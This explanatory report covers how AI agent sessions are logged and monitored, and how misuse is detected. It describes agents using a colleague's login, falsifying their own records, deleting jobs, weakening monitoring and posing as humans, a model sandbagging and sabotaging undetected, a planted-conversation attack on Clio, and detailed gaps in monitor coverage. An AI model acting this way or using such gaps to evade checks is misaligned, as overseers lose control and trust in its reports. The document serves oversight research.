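An attacker who sends the same dangerous prompt 100 times leaves an obvious pattern, but only someone who has stored and linked all 100 attempts can see it. Agents make this harder because a single session leaves several kinds of record, and no one organisation holds them all.

### The layers of one session

In one of Lim and Neo's runs, an agent opened a pull request with a colleague's login. If this had happened in a real session at a software company, five layers of records could contain traces of it.

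| Layer | Trace of this session | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The request, and a message that the pull request is open | Openly harmful requests, harmful advice, complaints from the user | Actions that the agent leaves out of its answer |
| Chain of thought | A remark that switching accounts might be risky | Whether the agent noticed a limit before crossing it | Mistakes the agent didn't notice, and reasons it didn't write down |
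| Tool calls | The command that switched accounts | Deleted files, use of stray credentials, disabled controls | What a program did after the agent started it, and whether the user had allowed it |
| Identity and network logs | The colleague's account logging in from the agent's machine | Logins from unusual places, connections to systems out of bounds | The purpose of a connection, and whether a person or an agent used a shared login |
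| Effects on outside systems | A pull request in the colleague's name | Actual harm, even if nobody recorded the session | Which session caused it, and attempts that failed |

The agent's final message could be true and still leave out the change of account. The tool calls show the change but not whether the colleague had agreed to it. The two people may have settled that in a conversation that no AI company records.

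Accidents may leave no sign of trouble in the prompts, reasoning or tool calls. If an agent's memory has mixed up Alice's and Bob's passwords, for example, someone has to look at Alice's account to notice the mistake. Misuse is often clearest in the prompts, unless the user lies, for example by claiming that someone else's password is their own.

The chain of thought is often the best evidence of misalignment, but developers can make it less reliable through training. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn that if developers train a model with feedback on its reasoning, the model may stop writing down suspicious steps but still produce the unwanted behaviour.

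### Who holds which part

Suppose a retailer's employee uses an agent to update orders on a supplier's website, and the agent deletes some of them. A software firm built the agent on a model it rents through a cloud host.

| Organisation | What it usually sees | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text sent to the model, including tool results, and what the model writes | What the tools did afterwards, and what the retailer had authorised |
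| Cloud host | The customer's account and the amount and timing of its traffic, plus the content if the contract allows | The purpose of the work, and anything that runs elsewhere |
| Application maker (the software firm) | The agent's instructions, its tools and the calls it makes | The model's internal activity, and sometimes its full chain of thought |
| Business customer (the retailer) | Its own files, logins and network, and what its staff were allowed to do | How the model and the application produced the action |
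| Affected third party (the supplier) | Incoming requests and changes to its own systems | The prompt and the reasoning, and often whether an agent was involved at all |

Exactly who can read which records depends on the contracts and on whose computers run the model. If the cloud host runs it, the developer may receive much less data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents, and the businesses can't inspect the behaviour of the underlying model.

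Even the people using an agent may see little of what it does. Staufer and colleagues examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Ten gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions and showed its reasoning, and another six gave summaries of the reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

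In October 2026, Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* announced reports for business customers on how their teams use Claude. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* explains that an administrator picks a team and a period of up to 28 days, and Claude reads a sample of the stored conversations and sorts them by type of work. The detailed views hide names by default. If the company allows the administrator to reveal them, the system logs each time this happens. Sessions about health, politics, union activity or harassment complaints count only towards overall statistics.

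These reports are meant for tracking adoption and cost, and would be a poor way to find incidents. They include only a sample of sessions, so they would probably miss a single session in which an agent deleted a supplier's orders. Even if the sample included that session, the report would contain no summary of it if it also touched on an employee's health.

### When the developer keeps no data

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs after processing them. An automated filter can still check each request as it arrives. But the developer can't later search several weeks of requests for a pattern, or reread a session after a victim complains.

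Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The thief's requests come from a legitimate account, so a detector may need to compare them with the account's normal activity. Anthropic proposes combining zero retention with misuse detection by storing the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. It planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026, on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Until then, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

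This seems better than having no record, and it addresses a reasonable objection to sending confidential business data to an AI company. It may work less well if the customer is misusing the model, since a customer who controls the storage may also be able to delete the evidence. The gap before it is introduced also matters, because Anthropic says that models of this class have more potential for misuse and autonomous misbehaviour.

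When a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it without the developer knowing or receiving any logs. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. If someone runs such a model on a rented server, the cloud host may have account and network records. If they run it at home, the only records may be their own and those of anyone they harm.

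Developers can hide a watermark in a model's weights or train the model to give its name and version when asked. These techniques may help an investigator identify the model involved, but they don't identify the session or the user, because thousands of people may have downloaded the same model.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers (the companies that put a system on the market) and deployers (the organisations that use it) to keep logs from high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection,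 can change the period.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

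Even then, the duties will leave large gaps. A general coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, so the Act would not require logs of most sessions like the one with the colleague's login. The Act also doesn't list the exact data to record for most high-risk systems, and it is unclear whether a provider would have to keep the chain of thought. Organisations only have to keep logs under their control, so if a provider never receives the logs, the duty to keep them falls on the deployer alone.

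### Agent identifiers

In the example of the deleted orders, the supplier's log might contain only an account name and an internet address, and the agent may use the same ones as the retailer's staff. An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions that lets an outsider trace them to the session that caused them.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things an identifier can name: the model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the particular running copy, and the authority a person or organisation gave it. Tracing an action to a session requires identifying the running copy, because thousands of copies of the same agent may be active at once. Deciding who is responsible also requires a record of the authority. This is difficult when an agent hands part of its job to another agent, which may hand it on again. Otsuka and colleagues found no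 deployed standard for verifying such a chain.

Web browsers send a short text that identifies them, but any program can copy it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes similar labels for agents, giving the agent's name and version, whom it represents and what it intends to do, with a cryptographic signature to prevent impersonation. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its web requests, and a website can check the signature against a public key. The signature shows that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which conversation caused it. To find out, the website would need OpenAI to match the request to a conversation, and OpenAI would need to have kept a record of that conversation.

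In Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 AI agents, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites. Seven agents published stable identifying text and IP address ranges that websites could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

More of the necessary technology became available in 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID among the services for managing agents' identities and access. It also describes A2A, a standard for communication between agents. Version 1.0, which appeared in March 2026, specifies "agent cards" that describe an agent to others, but A2A leaves decisions about identity and authority to other standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Chinese standards documents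 on identity codes for agents.

Few organisations seem to treat agents as having their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% do, while 45.6% run agents on shared keys. When several agents share a key, a log can show that one of them acted but not which one.

Identifiers work best when the agent's operator wants to be identifiable. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Someone using an open-weight model to commit a crime has even less reason to add a label. An agent can also avoid identification without being told to. In AISI's July exercise, agents invented human identities. A signature on their web requests might not have been visible to the people who read their messages.

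### Finding patterns without reading conversations

People tell AI systems about their illnesses and their employers' secrets, so developers have good reasons to limit what their own staff can read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential five-step system that Anthropic built to analyse conversations under such limits.

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
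2. The system groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. It drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Looking at groups of conversations can also reveal misuse that no single conversation would. For example, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

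The minimum group size protects users because a description of many people's conversations is less likely to identify any one of them. For the same reason, it can hide a single dangerous case. Suppose the minimum is 50, and one conversation in a million contains a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen. If that conversation is unlike the others, it may end up in a tiny group, which the system drops. If it resembles ordinary biology questions, it may join a group of 5,000. If a model then reads 50 summaries from this group, there is a 1% chance that the dangerous one is among them. Even if it is, the model may leave it out of the description, which is meant to cover what the group has in common.

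Real cases can be almost as rare. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) describes using the system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to analyse 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.002% contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules, which is about 5 conversations if that share applies to the whole sample. A group of 50 would need a sample of about 2.5 million, even if all the requests were similar enough to form one group. Anthropic could presumably count them because it already knew what to look for. Equally rare misuse that nobody had anticipated would be much harder to find.

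For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. This keeps small groups visible, but a single case can still go unnoticed in a large group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". Clio also can't analyse accounts with zero-retention agreements.

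Later work has mostly been about how well the method protects privacy. *Urania* (2025) replaces Clio's informal safeguards with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record hardly changes the result. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 1, a warning that would appear in 1 of 1,000 reports without a particular dangerous conversation can appear in at most about 2.7 of 1,000 with it. A system with this guarantee therefore can't reliably report a single case, however alarming it is. A developer that wants to find such cases needs a separate process with access to the original records.

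Clio's minimum group size gives a weaker guarantee, because an attacker can fill a group with fake conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats. If the minimum was 50, the attacker would add 49 conversations that resembled the target's, so that the target's own conversation completed the group. The fake conversations contained hidden instructions to reveal the target's illness. An attacker who knew the person's age, sex and one symptom could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic's outside auditors had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations.

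The attack matters more now that people outside Anthropic can see some results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, designed their own studies. Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations, and its staff checked every group before sharing the results. The pilot gives outsiders a rare view of real use, but it left out business accounts and API traffic, so it can't show what agents do in most companies' systems.

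### Records that an agent can alter

A complete set of logs can still be wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of some of their own records in the July 2026 incident.

Any record that an agent can alter therefore needs a second record, made by a separate system and kept where the agent can't reach it. That system could be the gateway that carries the agent's network traffic or the service that receives its commands. A copy of the agent's own log is not enough, because it would repeat any false entries. In the pull request example, the agent's transcript might show a harmless command while the code-hosting service recorded a login to the colleague's account at the same moment. An investigator with both records could see that the transcript was false or incomplete, but would probably have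 to get the service's record from another company.

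## Automated monitors and human review

AI agents produce far more records than people can read, so developers use monitors to choose a small number of sessions for human review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement for agents that work inside AI companies. A separate model reads transcripts after the agent has acted and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge the flagged cases and decide how to respond. This is called offline monitoring because it does not stop actions while they are happening.

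### One session through the pipeline

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes the company's pipeline in some detail. Suppose an Anthropic engineer asks Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to repair a failing test. The agent finds a login it wasn't meant to use and forces an unreviewed change into the shared code. Anthropic says the model attempts things like this very rarely. The session would go through six stages.

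1. The user may see the command before it runs, because Claude Code usually asks for approval of commands that are not on the user's list of permitted ones.
2. The system selects actions to check. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least 10% of code edits and commands.
3. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 looks for misaligned behaviour in the selected action and in the agent's other actions in that session. It flagged roughly 10,000 cases a week.
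4. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 discards common kinds of false alarm.
5. Another tool summarises the remaining transcripts. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.
6. Staff decide whether to investigate. They put more effort into major problems and less into rare failures that have no clear path to catastrophe.

Harm at the very end of a session is the easiest to miss. The monitor reads earlier actions along with the one selected for review, so each later action gives it another chance to see the harm. If the system picks 10% of actions at random and the agent stops straight after the forced change, the monitor has only a 10% chance of seeing that change. The chance rises to 65% if the agent takes nine more actions, and to 96% if it takes 29 more.

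Cases can drop out at every later stage too. The table follows 100 real cases through a pipeline with invented rates.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Real cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The system selects the session | 50% | 50 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 45 |
| The filter keeps it | 80% | 36 |
| A reviewer opens it | 50% | 18 |
| The reviewer recognises the problem | 90% | 16 |

The developer could truthfully report that its monitor has a recall of 90%, although the whole pipeline detects 16% of cases. A perfect monitor would raise that figure only to 18%, while having reviewers open every case that reached them would raise it to 32%.

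Someone also has to act on a problem once it is recognised, as the alerts missed in July 2026 showed. Anthropic had not evaluated its follow-up investigations. It expected them to catch blatant misalignment, but perhaps not subtler cases.

### How much the monitors read

By August 2026 Anthropic was running two monitors over its internal traffic. One read only the model's outputs, and the other also read the model's inputs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors covered.

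| Internal traffic | What the monitor read | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

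About half of the text from common agent software reached the second monitor at some point. After filtering, people reviewed about 50 trajectories a week.

Where the gaps in coverage are matters more than the average coverage. According to the commentary, all the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk occurred in traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%. If the system samples each call independently at that rate, there is about an 18% chance that the monitor checks at least one call in a session of 100.

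In another incident, an employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents without permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that offline monitoring now covered most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

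OpenAI says its monitoring system covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with most of the rest coming from unusual or local set-ups. This is much better than checking a small sample, but the missing sessions are not a random 0.1%, and unusual set-ups may carry unusual risks. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

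With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to public use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that misalignment monitors cover all external use of Astra that involves tools, and that they require significant computing power. GovAI knew of no company besides Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about its offline monitoring.

### Checking before an action or afterwards

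Offline monitoring could not have restored the deleted jobs. To prevent such harm, a person or an automated monitor has to check the action before it runs.

| Type of check | Delay to the work | Main cost | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves a command | Until the user answers | The user's attention | Anything the user recognises as harmful |
| A monitor checks each action first | Usually seconds per action | Computing power, and work stopped by false alarms | Anything that looks harmful before it runs |
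| A monitor reviews the session afterwards | None | Computing power and reviewers' time | Further harm, if someone responds in time |

Approval by users is the simplest of these methods, but Anthropic found that it seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Users stop reading commands carefully because nearly all of them are harmless. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

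Automated checks avoid the boredom that affects human reviewers, but their delays and false alarms add up over a long session. If an agent takes 200 actions in a session and each check takes three seconds, the checks add 10 minutes. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless sessions of this length. At 1%, the figure rises to about 87%. More false alarms are acceptable when a monitor reviews sessions afterwards, since they take up reviewers' time but don't interrupt anyone's work.

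A check before the action also has less information than a later review. Copying a customer list to a temporary folder looks harmless until the agent uploads the folder to a public website. A monitor that reads the whole session afterwards sees both steps, but one that checks actions in advance has to stop the upload before it happens. It therefore seems sensible to block a short list of hard-to-undo actions, such as deleting shared data or publishing files, and to review the rest later. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents in the deletion incident from bypassing permissions.

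Faster review narrows the gap between the two methods. OpenAI has said that it sends more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. That is quick for human review, but an agent that acts every ten seconds could take another 180 actions in that time. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a shorter delay could eventually let the system check actions before they happen.

### Actions, reasoning and internal activity

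What a monitor can detect also depends on what it reads. Suppose an agent simplifies a company's login rules and leaves out the one that requires a second proof of identity. A monitor that reads only the agent's actions may flag the missing rule as dangerous, but it would also need to read the agent's chain of thought to tell whether the agent made a mistake or planned to make a later break-in easier.

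Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best when the model needs that reasoning to do something difficult. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on mathematics problems without letting it write out its reasoning. The model could solve about half of the problems that take a person 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes if the prompt repeated the problem five times. With written reasoning and tools, it could do many tasks that take a specialist hours. A complicated plan for sabotage would therefore probably leave traces in its written reasoning.

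In September 2026 OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitoring had become a weaker safeguard. GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so the company thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

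These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor. The trend is still worrying because developers rely heavily on reading the chain of thought. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that monitorability "has no good substitute now".

A less readable chain of thought also makes the monitors' results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, which may well be right. But a model that writes down less incriminating reasoning would also receive fewer flags, even if it behaved the same way. Comparing flags based only on actions would help separate the two explanations.

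Training that gives a model feedback on its reasoning can make the problem worse. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause one. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty when it added a classifier to some training environments in August, and modified the classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it.

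A third kind of monitor reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Researchers collect activations from examples of, say, honest and deceptive behaviour, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The probe then scores new activations as the model works. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. *Rogue AI agents* asks whether such signals could reveal problems when the text and actions look fine.

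Probes would be valuable if chains of thought became less informative, but they have weaknesses. They need good examples of the behaviour, and they may learn something else that the examples have in common, as Heidari and colleagues' classifiers for test prompts may have done with formatting. A probe produces only a score, so a reviewer still has to look for evidence in the transcript. Most customers and outside evaluators can't use probes because they don't have access to the model's internals.

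### Planting cases to estimate recall

Developers estimate a monitor's recall without reading large amounts of live traffic by planting transcripts known to contain bad behaviour and counting how many the monitor flags. They often make these transcripts by instructing a model to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work, then removing the instruction so that the model seems to have acted on its own.

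Anthropic tested its Opus 4.5 monitor on four sets of planted cases:

- It flagged 91% of 187 artificial sessions that contained subtle attacks.
- It flagged all 37 of a set of simple attacks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had generated and AISI had supplied.
- It flagged 98% of 46 attacks from another group of outside researchers.
- It flagged all five of a set of real sessions that people had edited by hand to include harmful actions.

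The last set is probably the most realistic, but it has only five cases. A monitor with a recall of only 55% would have about a 5% chance of catching all five. The editors also didn't revise their attacks after seeing what the monitor caught, which someone trying to evade it would do.

The results also depend on who wrote the attacks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one, while another model watched for signs of it. Detection depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a monitor that catches an older model's attacks may miss those of a newer agent. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found no convincing link between how long a task takes a person and how easy an agent is to monitor while doing it. But METR used few tasks and made little effort to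 get the best performance out of the agents and monitors.

Planted cases can also be too easy to detect. A model told to do a side task often writes in its reasoning that it is starting that task, which a real saboteur would be unlikely to do. Removing such remarks makes the case harder, but may leave it unclear whether the transcript shows sabotage or a bad mistake. This is less of a problem if the developer defines the failure by its result, such as a missing login rule, because the result is the same whatever the model wrote.

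### GovAI's critique

GovAI argues that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published enough for outsiders to tell how well either company's offline monitoring works. Anthropic reported how often its monitor flagged planted cases, but not how many of those cases passed the later filters and reached a person. In the invented pipeline above, that would mean publishing the 90% and leaving out the later stages. The *Sabotage Risk Report* acknowledges that Anthropic hadn't evaluated the Sonnet 4.5 filter.

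OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that they hadn't. GovAI's objection is that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A method called capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two incomplete counts, shows how misleading the comparison can be. If the monitor finds n1 incidents, employees report n2, and m incidents appear in both lists, the estimated total is

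N = n1 × n2 / m.

If employees report a random sample of all incidents, the share of their reports that the monitor also caught, m/n2, estimates the monitor's recall. Dividing n1, the number of incidents the monitor caught, by that share estimates the total number of incidents.

Suppose there are 400 incidents, 200 of them obvious, and the monitor catches all the obvious ones and nothing else. Employees report 20 incidents, all obvious, so the monitor has caught those too. The estimated total is 200 × 20 / 20 = 200, half the true number, and the monitor appears to have a recall of 100% when it is really 50%. Even if employees reported all 200 obvious incidents, the estimate would still be 200.

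Now suppose the monitor catches a random half of the 400 incidents. It would catch about 10 of the 20 that employees report, giving the correct estimate of 200 × 20 / 10 = 400. The formula works only if the incidents that employees notice are no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest. This is unlikely when blatant behaviour is easier for both employees and the monitor to detect.

Reading random transcripts would avoid the bias, but it would take far too long. If the 400 incidents were spread over 10 million sessions, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 4% chance of including even one. Planted cases are more practical, and they are central to GovAI's five recommendations. Companies should:

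1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report the share of planted attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make planted attacks resemble the real attacks they are meant to represent.

The second and third recommendations would reveal losses that a monitor's recall doesn't measure, though whether their results are meaningful depends on the fifth. The coverage rates in Anthropic's August report largely meet the first. OpenAI's 30-minute promise for reviewing flagged cases partly meets the fourth, but it doesn't show how long a case can go without being flagged.

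Publishing a monitor's weaknesses could help attackers, or future models that learn about them in training. Anthropic withheld details of some weaknesses from its public report for this reason. That seems reasonable for instructions on how to defeat a monitor. The case for withholding overall detection rates is weaker, because they would help an attacker much less.

### An outside look at four companies

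Outsiders can learn more if companies give them internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

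METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that the four participating companies' monitoring systems had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but that the systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Readers can't tell which company had the weakest monitoring, because METR tried not to invite comparisons. The companies could also redact private information or withdraw without an announcement, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These conditions probably made it easier to get competitors to take part, but they give the public a general picture of monitoring in the industry, with little detail about any one company.

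The most direct evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitors while playing the part of an AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, and Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses. But METR found that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models need to write out this kind of planning, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

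That conclusion was reasonable for the models of early 2026, but it depends on the chain of thought remaining informative, and OpenAI's findings on Astra make it less certain. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine coding work (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

Developers therefore need to check regularly that their monitors are still working, as well as measure how well they perform. They can send planted cases through the live pipeline every day and raise an alarm if any don't reach a reviewer. This would catch ordinary faults too. Anthropic's classifiers for biological misuse were off for eleven months on traffic from outside contractors, and the setting that disabled them had also stopped their flags from being logged.

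## Detecting deliberate misuse

Monitors for misaligned agents watch the model, but in deliberate misuse the user has something to hide. The user can leave out the purpose of the work and change tactics after a refusal.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the requests in them looked ordinary. For example, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, draft tender documents and request quotations, as any buyer might. But some of the goods had military uses, and in briefings to a director the manager described the aim as getting round European trade controls.

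Sometimes no single company can see all of a misuse operation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps where about three in four profiles were AI personas posing as real people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, roughly 2.36 million in two weeks of April 2026. Other developers' models suggested replies for paid human workers and produced profile pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to humans.

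Adversaries also adapt to what a developer blocks. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable but gave up because of Anthropic's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A fall in blocked requests is therefore hard to interpret, since attackers may have switched to another model or found a way around the safeguards.

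### What one exchange shows

The first check on a public product is usually a misuse classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. It can stop an answer before the user has read it all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" consists of written rules that the developers use to generate training examples.

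Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Some answers look harmless without the question, so the researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. This needed about 50% more computing power, so they split the work into two stages. First, a probe of the model's internal activations screens every exchange. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

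Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can raise many false alarms because the system refuses nothing until the second stage has checked it. The final system takes less than a fortieth as much compute to run as the single exchange classifier.

A classifier of this kind still judges one conversation at a time. In one operation that Anthropic disrupted, an Iranian user was building tools to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user requested the work in smaller pieces over later sessions.

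### What an account's history adds

A developer can combine evidence from all of an account's sessions to detect a project that no single session reveals. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on three signals: who the user seems to be and what they intend, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could result.

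The score adds the signals. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them, so a zero for any signal makes the total zero. Suppose an inexperienced user with no bad intentions gets a coding agent to write a program that can spread from computer to computer. If the scores were 0 for intent, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for potential harm, the total would be 55 by addition and 0 by multiplication. Addition seems right for deciding which accounts deserve attention, though the total doesn't estimate whether an attack would succeed.

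The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16, and the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). Lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network, was a better sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since Guru and colleagues give such activities a high weight.

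The study also covers only accounts that Anthropic had already caught and knew enough about to classify. It can therefore compare malicious accounts with one another, but not with honest security testers' accounts or with malicious accounts that went undetected. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

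An account's history can be misleading because more than one person may use the account. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month using only access keys stolen from legitimate customers. In another case, Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated people.

### Linked accounts, analysts and tips

Linking accounts shows the scale of an operation. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories for political videos. Each account averaged about 52 headlines and 10 stories, which might not look unusual for someone who writes for a living. Viewed together, the accounts show a single program repeatedly requesting the same fixed batches of fake news.

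An account's link to a suspicious group is a reason to look at the account, but it doesn't prove misuse. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

Human analysts can add facts that are not in the developer's records. In an influence operation covering six continents, about 70 news websites looked independent of one another. Investigators found that the sites shared a hosting set-up and traced them to an advertising agency in France. Analysts can also use company records, press investigations and social media posts to help work out who is behind an account and whether its output reached anyone.

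Outside tips can start an investigation that no internal alert would have triggered. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a user producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about people returning to its own platform led to an account that was writing supposedly spontaneous political tweets in Kenya, in batches of 50. Both sources had seen activity outside Claude. Anthropic says it can no longer see an influence operation once the material is published.

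### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

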